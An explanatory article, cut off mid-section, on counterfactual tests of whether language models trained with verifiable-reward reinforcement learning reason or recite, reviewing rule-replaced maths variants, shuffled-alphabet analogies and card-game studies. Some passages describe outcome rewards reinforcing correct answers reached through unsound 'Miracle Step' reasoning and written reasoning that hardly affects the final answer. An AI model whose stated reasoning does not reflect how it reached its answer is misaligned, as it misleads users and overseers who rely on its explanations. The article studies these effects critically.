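# Counterfactual tests of language models trained by reinforcement learning

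## How a changed problem can separate reasoning from recitation

A counterfactual test probes how a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece, like the ones behind ChatGPT) arrives at its answers. The tester changes something in a familiar problem and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Researchers have applied such tests to models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and its successful attempts become more likely. These models score very well on standard benchmarks in mathematics and programming, but the scores alone don't show whether the training taught them to work problems out or to produce solutions that fit problems they have met before.

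In Python, the expression "qrstu"[4] gives "u", the letter at position 4, because Python counts positions from zero. Suppose a prompt describes a language identical to Python except that it counts from one. The result should now be "t", and a model that gives this answer has at least taken the new rule into account. If a model answers "u" instead, it may have misread the prompt or slipped, but if it does this over hundreds of such problems, it is more likely reciting, which means giving the answer or method that fits the familiar problem instead of the one stated. Ordinary Python would not have separated the two models, since both would have correctly answered "u".

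### Why rewarding the final answer leaves the question open

The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It repeats a loop of three steps.

The model first samples several attempts at a problem, say eight, each with worked reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random.

Then a program called the verifier checks each attempt and returns a reward. The verifier in *ReSI-Math* (2026), which is typical for mathematics, extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It does not check the reasoning before the answer.

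Last comes the reinforcing. An update shifts the model's parameters so that high-reward attempts become more likely and low-reward attempts less so. A common algorithm for this, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

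With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In the basic version, the score applies to the whole attempt, so a correct final answer reinforces every line of reasoning before it, sound or not.

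Reinforcement learning can reinforce recitation when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model has partly memorized a practice problem. One attempt derives the answer, while another reasons aimlessly and then gives the memorized number. Both receive a reward of 1, so the update makes both more likely.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found attempts that look a lot like recitation. They collected correct answers with unsound reasoning from a small model trained on final-answer rewards. Some contained what they call a Miracle Step, where the right result appears without a derivation. They then made the model answer with no written reasoning. On problems with Miracle Steps, the correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, against 63% for problems with other kinds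 of unsound reasoning. Because 64 candidates is a large number, estimation could account for some of these matches. Mang and colleagues call memorization a likely contributor but don't claim it is the whole explanation.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. RLVR generally raised accuracy across 40 tasks, but in 19 of them the written reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. In those cases the model might be reciting the answer, or it might be computing it internally without using the text it writes. Because the transcript doesn't reveal which method the model used, there is good reason to test its behaviour instead.

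RLVR does not necessarily train a model to recite, because on a practice problem the model has never seen, a remembered answer earns no reward and an attempt that works the problem out has the advantage. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, describe the usual effect as sharpening: the model becomes more likely to start with solutions it could already find. In their run, accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but even before training the model solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. If this description is right, RLVR amplifies whatever ways of reaching an answer the starting model (the model just before reinforcement learning) already had. Some of these will be recall and some will be calculation, and the proportions have to be measured.

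### What can change, and whether the answer should

The *original problem* is the benchmark problem before any change, and a *variant* is a changed version with its own correct answer or expected behaviour. A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording, numbers, names or format that often goes with the right answer but does not determine it, as the words "how many are left" often go with subtraction. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Contamination makes recitation easy, but a model can also recite without it by applying a familiar method to a problem that only resembles the ones it learned the method on.

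Testers change six sorts of thing. The examples in the table are invented.

| What changes | Example | Should the right answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A train runs at 60 km/h for 3 hours; now 70 km/h for 4 hours | Normally yes: 180 km becomes 280 km, by the same method |
| Names | The train becomes a ferry | No |
| One condition | Choose 3 people from 8; now two of the eight refuse to serve together | Usually: 56 ways become 50 |
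| Method needed | Find the minimum of *x* + 4/*x* for *x* > 0; now for *x* ≥ 3 | Usually: 4 becomes 13/3, and the textbook inequality no longer gives the minimum |
| A rule | Add 25 and 37 in base nine instead of base ten | Yes, if the tester picks the sum well: 62 becomes 63 |
| An irrelevant cue | Mention that the train driver is 40 years old | No |

These changes catch different failures. New numbers expose a memorised answer, but a model that has memorised the procedure will still answer correctly. Replacing a rule, such as the order of operations in arithmetic, exposes a memorised procedure because its steps now give wrong results. Changing a condition can also make a problem impossible, in which case no number is correct and the model should recognise that the problem has no solution.

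Tests that change a problem but should not change its answer need to be paired with tests that should change the answer. Otherwise, a model that ignored the prompt and always gave its stock answer would pass every renaming test. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how models represent upcoming decisions, pairs each base problem with a counterpart in which a different action is best, then applies the same renamings, reorderings of the rules and misleading reward decoys to both.

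Writing variants by hand is slow, and a fixed set can leak into the next model's training data. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues automated the work in *Re-Imagine* with a pipeline that translates a problem into symbolic form, alters that form, and generates as many variants as the tester wants. Across four widely used benchmarks, several families of models did worse on the altered problems.

### Eleven tasks and a comprehension check

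The current form of the design comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treat a task as a function of an input *x* and a set of background conditions *w*, which they call a world. For example, 25 + 37 is an input, and the use of base ten is part of the world. Ordinary benchmarks vary the input and keep the default world, whereas Wu and colleagues varied the world. Someone who knows the general procedure for addition should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, provided the two versions are equally hard.

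(The word "counterfactual" has an older use in causal inference, for questions such as what a student's exam score would have been with tutoring. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, work in that tradition, yet their benchmark also takes in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic, so the two uses do run together in the literature.)

The suite had 11 tasks, including arithmetic in other bases, programs that count from one, logic puzzles with premises contrary to common sense, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, guitar chords on a retuned guitar, and the card game SET with one rule inverted. Each changed task came with a comprehension check, a much easier question that a model can only get right if it has registered the change. For base nine, the model has to name the number that follows a given one, such as 30 after 28, since base nine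 has no digit 9. Without the check, a low score might only mean that the model had not understood the instruction.

GPT-4, the strongest of the four models Wu and colleagues tested, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base ten when told to think step by step, and 38.6% in base nine. It scored 90% on the base-nine comprehension check. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%, though it easily named the new starting squares. Its accuracy on the logic puzzles fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%. The "qrstu" expression above is one of the check items for programming. GPT-4 got about 91% of such one-line expressions right under one-based counting, but it correctly predicted the output of whole programs only 24.8% of the time, against 73.5% in ordinary Python.

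These figures are out of date, since all four models predate the reasoning models that RLVR produced, but the argument about how to read them still applies. The 2023 data are less damning than the headline gap suggests. GPT-4 did better in base sixteen (74.0%), which programmers use all the time, than in base nine, and its base-nine score rose to 88.4% with 16 worked examples in the prompt. A model with no grasp of addition beyond base-ten recall could hardly do that. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum, which seems right.

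They also flagged the assumption that the test most depends on, which is that the original and changed problems are equally difficult. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than sums in base ten. A melody in an unusual key may take two steps, recalling it in the usual key and then transposing it. Humans, too, reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the correct inference, a well-established finding that Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) start from in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. So a model that does worse on the changed problems could still be reasoning, but less reliably because the material is unfamiliar.

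### The permuted-alphabet dispute

The equal-difficulty assumption is hard to defend in practice, as a dispute over letter-string analogies shows. If a b c d becomes a b c e, for example, what should i j k l become? Most people say i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many such problems. Critics reran the test with a shuffled alphabet, which they printed in the prompt, and the models' scores fell.

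Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled version also requires counting. To see how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to find their positions, and language models of the time were bad at counting along a list. One of their examples uses an alphabet containing the stretches "k w b f z t" and "q a h v g m". The string q a h v becomes q a h m, a jump of two places for the last letter, so k w b f should become k w b t. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of human participants. Without code it did significantly worse. Consistent with their explanation, the model with code got nine out of ten problems wrong when asked to extend a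 sequence by a jump of two, and on those it had not used code to measure the jump.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) disputed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They pointed out that solving the analogies requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 scored between 97% and 100% when asked for the letter after or before a given one in their altered alphabets. Yet on the simplest analogies, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, it got 45.2% right, while human participants got 75.4%. Human accuracy also stayed roughly level as the alphabets were altered more, while the models' accuracy fell.

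On jumps of one place, Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument, because their check tests almost exactly the skill that was supposed to be missing. It covers jumps of two less well, since the solver must first notice that a letter has been skipped, and the check doesn't test that. Neither side completely separated the subskill from the analogy. Still, Webb and colleagues' method of supplying the suspect subskill and seeing whether the gap closes is useful for any variant.

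The dispute matters for reinforcement learning because a model trained to write long reasoning can go through a shuffled alphabet letter by letter. If RLVR makes the model do this more reliably, accuracy on variants will rise even if the model is as inclined as before to give familiar answers.

### Retests on newer models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning. They compared common tasks with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Older models did far worse on at least some of the rare variants, but o1-preview scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones.

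Scores that close to the ceiling can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. When the hidden message in a simple cipher was an improbable sentence, o1 decoded a 12-place letter shift, which is uncommon online, less accurately than the common 13-place shift. Message probability by itself also made a large difference, with cipher accuracy rising from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. So o1 handled changed tasks much better than its predecessors but still did better on familiar versions when the tasks were difficult. However, o1 differed from the models it was compared with in more than its reinforcement learning.

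Two years later, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems to five recent models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. The results show that a shuffled alphabet is no longer an obstacle for the best models. GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting solved 99.17% of problems with jumps of one and 97.33% with jumps of two. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored lowest, with 58.67% and 29.50%. The second figure is well below the earlier human score of 51.5%.

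The spread among the rest is harder to interpret. Some of the lowest scores came from repairing a faulty sequence, where Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got 3% at jumps of two. Long and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched a single key. In Webb and colleagues' earlier experiment, all ten of GPT-4's errors on the same task followed a different but valid rule, so some of these failures may be defensible answers. Long and colleagues also used only one shuffled alphabet, and they did not test the ordinary alphabet, so the drop in scores can't be computed.

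Strong models still do poorly when they have to discover the changed rule themselves. In *SciGame* (2026), models propose inputs or receive observations and try to work out a scientific law, real or altered. On altered versions of historical laws, every language model's success rate under strict scoring was zero. Discovering a rule is harder than following one stated in the prompt, so the two kinds of result should be reported separately.

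### The four-way comparison

All of these studies measure finished models. To learn what reinforcement learning did, one also needs to test the starting model. This gives four accuracies, because both the starting model and the trained model are tested on the original problems and on the variants. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems answered correctly in a single attempt, averaged over several samples.

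| | Original problems | Variants | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| Trained model | 80% | 50% | 30 | 37.5% |

Whether training made the model more dependent on familiar problems depends on the measure. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on the original problems and from 20% to 50% on the variants. The drop from originals to variants therefore grew from 20 to 30 points, which indicates more dependence. But the relative drop (the drop divided by accuracy on the originals) shrank from one half to three eighths, which indicates less. An author who reports only one of these measures can support either conclusion, so it is sensible to report all four accuracies and say which comparison the conclusion rests on. A claim that training damaged the model's ability to handle changed problems would require accuracy on the variants to fall, and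 here it rose by 30 points.

Without the starting model's scores in the top row, the trained model's 30-point drop, from 80% on the original problems to 50% on the variants, doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught it to recite. If the starting model had scored 75% and 65%, training would have done harm, lowering accuracy on variants by 15 points. If it had scored 60% and 10%, training would have shrunk a 50-point drop to 30 and multiplied accuracy on variants by five. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a reinforcement-trained model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.80% to 41.20% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. This result is evidence about the model, but it doesn't by itself show what training changed.

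Even four numbers can mislead if the samples are small. With 100 problems in each cell of the table, and treating the cells as independent, the standard error of the change in the drop is

√[(0.4·0.6 + 0.2·0.8 + 0.8·0.2 + 0.5·0.5) / 100] = 0.09

or 9 points. The drop grew by 10, so that growth is barely distinguishable from noise, while the 30-point gain on variants is safe. Building each variant from one of the originals usually helps, because hard problems tend to be hard in both versions and part of the noise cancels.

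The final model also has to be compared with the model that reinforcement learning started from. Developers often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, to the raw model before reinforcement learning. Comparing the final model with the raw one therefore attributes the effects of both stages to RLVR. A raw model may also lose marks because it doesn't put its answer where the verifier looks, and a little training of almost any kind fixes this on both originals and variants. Where the budget allows, the cleanest design adds a control, which is a copy of the same starting model given SFT on the same problems. If the control shows the same pattern on variants, the practice problems are a more likely cause than reinforcement learning specifically.

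## Mathematics problems with a rule replaced

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* reports that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's own test problems gave a model almost no advantage over reinforcement learning on the practice problems. The researchers argued that a good score on unseen problems is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, and that benchmarks need harder tests. For one such test, they replaced a rule of mathematics in each problem and checked whether the model followed the new rule.

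### Training on the test problems

The team worked with two instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B for short). A benchmark usually comes in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. The researchers trained one copy of each model with GRPO on the training split and another copy on the test split, then scored both on the test split. They call the copy that practised on the test split the oracle. The Oracle Performance Gap, or OPG, is its advantage as a share of its own pass@1:

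OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

They did the same with SFT, where the ordinary copy learned from worked solutions that another model had written. The benchmarks were MATH (12,500 competition problems), GSM8K (8,500 grade-school word problems), HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams) and DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems that the team compiled). These are the 7B model's scores on the test splits, in percent:

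| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO, training split | GRPO, test split | SFT, training split | SFT, test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | 42.00 | 64.20 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 75.36 | 79.04 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 35.52 | 52.24 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 23.51 | 36.76 |

With GRPO, the two copies perform almost equally, and the OPG on MATH is −0.05%. The researchers got similar results with another algorithm (DAPO), with Meta's Llama-3-8B, on three benchmarks outside mathematics, and under several training and sampling settings. The gap never exceeded 1.6%.

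With SFT, the 7B model's gap on MATH is 34.58%. This isn't good evidence of how SFT normally generalises, because SFT made both copies of the model worse. Even the oracle, the copy trained on the MATH test problems, scored 64.20%, below the starting model's 68.80%. On HeadQA, the SFT oracle's score matches the starting model's to two decimals at both model sizes, which may be a copying error.

### What a gap near zero can mean

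The near-zero OPG doesn't show whether the benchmarks are at fault or the model has learned a general skill. The researchers blame the benchmarks. They argue that the test split resembles the training split so closely that seeing the test problems in advance doesn't help, and so the benchmarks can't distinguish generalisation from pattern matching. But a model that had learned a general skill from the training split would also gain nothing from seeing the test problems early, so its OPG would be zero too.

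It could also be that GRPO is a bad way to memorise. SFT shows the model the answer, whereas GRPO only rewards the model's own attempts when they match it. The model made five attempts at each problem in each of five passes through the data, so each problem produced at most 25 right-or-wrong signals. The model learns nothing from five wrong attempts, so the "oracle" got no help with the test answers it could not find itself.

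The HeadQA scores fit this explanation best. Training on other medical questions raised the 7B model's score by 23 points, and training on the test questions themselves added only 0.4 more. If GRPO had stored answers in the model, that should have helped on a test of medical facts. The training more likely changed how the model uses what it already knows, or how reliably it gives its choice in the expected form. The MATH result suggests the same, since training on just a tenth of the training split took the 7B model to 73.64%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) similarly distinguishes new knowledge from changed behaviour. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finished all eight of its attempts at the problem and got every one wrong, and it finds that such gains are rare.

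The gap reappears on hard problems. The researchers sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, trained a separate 7B model on each level and tested all five models on every level's training problems. The model trained on the hardest level solved 64.0% of those problems, while the other four solved between 52.0% and 57.0%. On the easiest level, training on the problems gave an average advantage of under 3 points. Some of the advantage on hard problems may come from training at that level of difficulty rather than on those particular problems. Still, the results show that a near-zero average can hide real differences.

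A near-zero OPG is a good reason to doubt that the test split can detect training on the test set, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks a general skill.

### Letting a model write the variants

To test for recitation directly, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the variants. For each MATH problem, Gemini had to find a core rule the solution relies on, invent a plausible rule that contradicts it, rewrite the problem to state the new rule, and write a step-by-step solution using only that rule. This solution supplied the answer key. The team counted a response as correct only if it applied the stated rule and no other.

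*CogMath* (2025) had already prompted a language model to change the definition of a concept in a problem while keeping the numbers. In its example, the area of a rectangle becomes length plus width, so a rectangle 7 inches wide and four times as long has an "area" of 35 instead of 196. Machine-written variants take little effort to produce and can cover many kinds of rule, but someone has to check them.

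Three PhD students audited 50 of Gemini's variants. They judged 93.34% unambiguous, meaning the new rule is explicit and clearly overrides the usual one. They judged 94.67% solvable, meaning the problem contains enough information for a valid answer under the new rule. Neither criterion covers whether Gemini's answer was right.

Accuracy fell steeply on the variants. After GRPO training on MATH, the 7B model scored 74.80% on the original problems and 41.20% on the variants. The 3B model went from 64.20% to 36.00%. The relative drops were almost the same, 45% and 44%. The test had 500 problems, according to a later paper by the same lead authors, so the standard error of each score is about 2 points and chance can't explain the drops.

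### Three published failures

The paper prints three of the failures in full. In one, the model has to evaluate

f(x) = (3x − 2) / (x − 2)

at x = 0 under an order of operations named PESAMD, in which subtraction and addition come before multiplication and division. Subtracting first makes the numerator 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and got a numerator of 3 × 0 − 2 = −2 and an answer of 1.

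This looks like recitation, though the notation makes that less certain. People write 3x − 2 without brackets because multiplication normally comes first, and the missing multiplication sign makes 3x look like a single quantity. A reader could apply PESAMD to expressions with every sign written out and still treat 3x as one number, which gives 1. The new rule also turns the function into 3(x − 2)/(x − 2), which equals 3 for every x except 2, and probably no one would have chosen to ask about that function. Writing the numerator as 3 × x − 2 would have made a better test.

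Another variant changes the rule for counting the divisors of 12. The usual rule adds one to each exponent in 12 = 2² × 3¹ and multiplies the results: (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6. The variant defines the number of divisors as the sum of those terms, which gives 3 + 2 = 5, but the model answered 6.

The new rule here contradicts a fact, whereas the order of operations is a convention that can be changed without contradiction. The number 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) whatever formula one uses, so a model that listed them would also answer 6, without reciting anything from memory. The answer key is correct only if "number of divisors" is redefined to mean the new quantity. For 6 = 2 × 3, the sum and the product are both 4, so the answer wouldn't have shown which rule the model used.

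In the last example, a car travels 120 km in 2 hours, and the problem defines average speed as time divided by distance. The answer key gives 2/120 = 1/60 km/h, and the model answered 60 km/h. The key has the wrong unit, because time divided by distance is measured in hours per kilometre. With the right unit, 1/60 of an hour per kilometre describes the same motion as 60 km/h. The model did ignore the instruction, but Gemini followed it only in part, using the new definition for the number and the old one for the unit.

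### How much of the drop is recitation

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* calls the PESAMD failure "definitive evidence" that the model is a pattern-matching engine that recites knowledge and not a flexible reasoner. This claim goes well beyond the data, because the 7B model answered 41.20% of the variants correctly. A model that only recited would be right on a variant only when the old and new answers were the same. Unless that was very common in this set, the model followed the new rule in a good share of cases.

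The paper also doesn't report how many wrong answers match the answer to the original problem, which would have been the most direct measure of recitation. Without that count, readers can't distinguish a model that applied PESAMD but made an arithmetic error from one that never applied it.

Slips are likely, because the variants may well be harder than the original problems, and the 7B model already failed a quarter of those. Under PESAMD a solver has to reinterpret every polynomial before starting, and practised moves such as expanding brackets no longer work the same way. Bad variants must also account for some of the drop, since about 5% of the variants have no valid answer on the audit's figures. Wrong keys could add to the drop, but they can't plausibly explain all of it. If the model could really solve 74.80% of the variants, Gemini's keys would have to be wrong or unusable in about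 45% of cases to lower the model's score to 41.20%.

These results don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the paper doesn't report the starting models' scores on the variants. Half of the four-way comparison is therefore missing. GRPO had raised the 7B model's MATH score by only about 5 points and the 3B model's by about 2. Since those gains were so small, the starting models probably also do much worse on the variants than on ordinary problems. In 2023, before RLVR was in use, GPT-4 already did much worse in base nine than in base ten.

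Two small models trained with GRPO on ordinary mathematics lost nearly half their accuracy when a problem stated an unfamiliar rule, and in at least some of the failures they applied the familiar rule instead. A good MATH score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a rule in the prompt that conflicts with what it has learned.

### A follow-up with the same problems

A few months later, two of the same lead authors used the test again in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where removing unsolvable items left 472 of the 500. They report that models trained on final-answer rewards often restate the new rule ("Addition is now before Multiplication") and then return to the usual order a few steps later. They don't give a rate, but the pattern suggests that some failures come from misapplying the rule rather than misunderstanding it, a distinction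 that Wu and colleagues drew with their comprehension checks.

The follow-up is not an independent replication. Its 7B scores for final-answer training are 79.24% on the original problems and 43.64% on the variants, and its 3B scores are 68.01% and 38.14%. Dividing the earlier paper's counts of correct answers (374, 206, 321 and 180 out of 500) by 472 gives exactly these four scores. New measurements would be extremely unlikely to match in this way, and the match would also mean that both models had failed all 28 discarded problems even in their original form.

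The paper adds results for Llama-3-8B, which scored 46.44% on the originals and 22.03% on the variants. It also compares final-answer rewards with process supervision, which rewards each step of the reasoning. The 7B model scored 73.35% on the variants with process supervision and 43.64% with final-answer rewards, while the two versions were within 2 points of each other on the originals. If this result holds up, it removes much of the concern that the variants are too difficult or have wrong answer keys, since a model of the same size matched the key on nearly three quarters of them. However, the paper gives few details of the process-supervised training. If the step checker rewarded steps that followed contrary rules, the model was in effect trained on the skill being tested.

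Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the drop. It assumes that on the training problems a shortcut predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Given these assumptions, it is unsurprising that training on final answers favours the shortcut, but whether they hold for MATH is disputed. They also take the wider gap in the larger Qwen model (35.60 points against 29.87) as a sign that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. However, the larger model also did better on the variants, and both models lost about the same share of their accuracy.

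### Variants with computed answers

Other groups have replaced rules without relying on a model to write the answer key. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes short calculations, such as 15 + 4, from GSM8K and changes them in nine ways, including swapping the meanings of operators, exchanging two digits, and adding a constant to every result. A program computes the new answers and counts how often the old answer is still correct by chance. This happened 19.8% of the time overall, and from 0% to 65% of the time depending on the change.

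When the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 83.7% right and Qwen2.5-72B, ten times the size of the larger model in the MATH test, got 81.7%. Removing the lucky matches left the Qwen score unchanged. The problems are mostly single calculations, far easier than competition mathematics, so these scores can't be compared with the 41.20%. They do show that models can follow a stated rule against habit when the underlying problem is well within their ability. Changing the number base was still hard for Qwen2.5-72B, which got only 43.6% right even with the base stated and 512 worked examples in the prompt.

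O'Brien and colleagues also measured the effect of the familiar rule separately from the difficulty of the task. In this experiment, the model had to infer each operator's meaning from examples alone. With eight examples, Qwen2.5-72B got 28.8% right when the familiar operator signs had swapped meanings, and 96.4% when meaningless capital letters replaced them. The task was otherwise the same, so most of the difficulty came from what the model already associated with the signs. This is clearer evidence of interference than the drop on MATH, though it concerns rules that the model had to infer.

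The same study sorted wrong answers into reversions to ordinary arithmetic and novel errors, which were failed attempts at something else. As the number of examples grew, reversions generally became rarer and novel errors more common. Treating every wrong answer as recitation would have missed that change. With eight examples, a mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than the general version, scoring 25.3% against 29.1%. The two versions differ in more than one kind of training, so the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

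GPT-5 is the newest model in these arithmetic tests. The closest evidence for models from 2026 comes from the shuffled-alphabet experiment, where GPT-5.4 followed an unfamiliar letter order almost perfectly.

### Counting the recited answers

The most direct count of recitation comes from *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), a study with another purpose. It trained small models to write a solution as a graph, a list of operations that a program can run. To keep the models from relying on remembered GSM8K answers, a script gave the four arithmetic signs new meanings in each problem. For instance, *a* + *b* might mean 2*a* + 3*b*, so 5 + 3 becomes 19. The prompt stated the new meanings, and the program applied them when it ran the graph.

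In one experiment, the models also had to write the final answer themselves. After SFT and then GRPO with rewards for the graph and the answer, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new answer in 44.29% of problems. But its written answers matched the new answer in 0.20% of problems and the original GSM8K answer in 42.0%.

The researchers conclude that the model produced memorised answers, but ordinary calculation would explain the figures just as well. The graph looks the same whether the signs have their old or new meanings, so a model can set it up correctly, use normal addition and multiplication, and arrive at the original answer without having seen that answer before. That would also explain why 42.0% is so close to 44.29%. Either way the model answered the familiar problem, but in this case its fault would be applying a memorised rule, not recalling a memorised answer.

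GRPO didn't fix this, even though the reward favoured written answers that matched the new key. But if a model gets the new answer right once in 500 tries, only about 3% of groups of 16 will contain a success to reinforce. When Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same redefined problems with ordinary written reasoning instead of graphs, GRPO reached 24% and SFT on adapted worked solutions reached 37%. SFT had the advantage of showing the model how to calculate with the new signs.

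### What training does to a familiar rule

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this effect with the before-and-after comparison that the MATH test lacks. They trained very small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed, the key never works and a hammer does. If a share *ν* of locks has changed, then after *k* failures with the key the probability that this lock has changed is

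π(*k*) = *ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) · 0.2ᵏ)

With *ν* = 0.05, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Given the game's limit on moves, switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch.

Before reinforcement learning, the models assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the correct values. GRPO changed these figures to 10% and 77%. It thus raised the probability of the familiar tool after one failure, when that tool was still the better choice, and lowered it after two, when the hammer was better.

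The result reversed when the practice games had rarely included the switch. When it appeared in one of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it, and GRPO reduced the small probability that the starting model had assigned to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the one-in-232 level. Learning depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one successful switch, and a run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning it.

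These are toy models, and they had to detect the change without being told about it in a prompt. But the mechanism is general enough to suggest how GRPO on MATH should affect a model. Ordinary mathematics problems always obey the ordinary rules, so practice on them never rewards a model for following a replaced rule, and it could make the familiar rule more dominant. The starting models' scores would show whether this happened in the two Qwen models, but they are missing.

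Practice on problems that require hypothetical reasoning can have the opposite effect. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen models short programs with a hidden value. The model sees the output for one input and must infer what the hidden value could have been, then work out the output for a different input. This task is "counterfactual" in the causal-inference sense and takes a different skill from following a replaced rule. GRPO on programs with simple if-else branches raised accuracy on unfamiliar program structures to 1.5 to 2 times the starting model's accuracy, and also improved accuracy on word problems with a hidden quantity. SFT on a stronger model's solutions raised accuracy on the practised kind of program but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds.

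## A card game with changed card values

Reinforcement learning and SFT also had opposite effects in the best-known experiment on changed rules, a card game. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one set of values for jacks, queens and kings and tested it with another. More reinforcement learning raised the model's score under the new values, and more SFT lowered it. This is the main evidence that RLVR can teach a model to follow changed rules, and it contrasts with the collapse of the mathematics models under replaced rules. But the gain on cards was small, and according to later experiments, much of SFT's failure came from its training examples.

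### Making 24

In the game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. The face cards (J, Q and K) all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Each prompt includes the rule, and a solver program makes sure that every hand has a solution.

Take the hand J, K, 2, 2. Under the training rule the solution is a plain sum:

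10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24

Under the test rule the same sum gives 11 + 13 + 2 + 2 = 28, and the model needs

11 + 13 + 2 − 2 = 24

Changing one sign is enough in this hand, but other hands need a different approach. For A, 3, K, 6, with the ace counting as 1, a solution under the training values is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1, and a solution under the test values is 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3.

The model has to list the cards, then their values, then the formula, so the lucky matches that complicate other tests are unlikely. Every test hand contains at least one face card, and the verifier rejects formulas with numbers that aren't in the hand, so a model that still writes 10 for a king fails.

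Requiring a face card makes the test harder in a second way, because the model must calculate with card values of 11, 12 and 13, which did not appear in training. A model could fail because it treats a king as 10, or because it reads the king correctly but fails at the arithmetic, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish these two causes.

### One starting model, two kinds of further training

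Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes text and images. They first trained it on the game with SFT. Without this step, reinforcement learning failed in every run because the model produced long, rambling responses that the verifier couldn't score. In one published example, the model starts writing a Python program to search for the formula.

The researchers trained one copy of this shared starting model with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. This experiment therefore has both the starting model's score and the SFT control that the MATH experiment lacked.

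The SFT examples paired each prompt with a correct answer, without reasoning or failed attempts. For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO compares an attempt's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, rather than with a group average.

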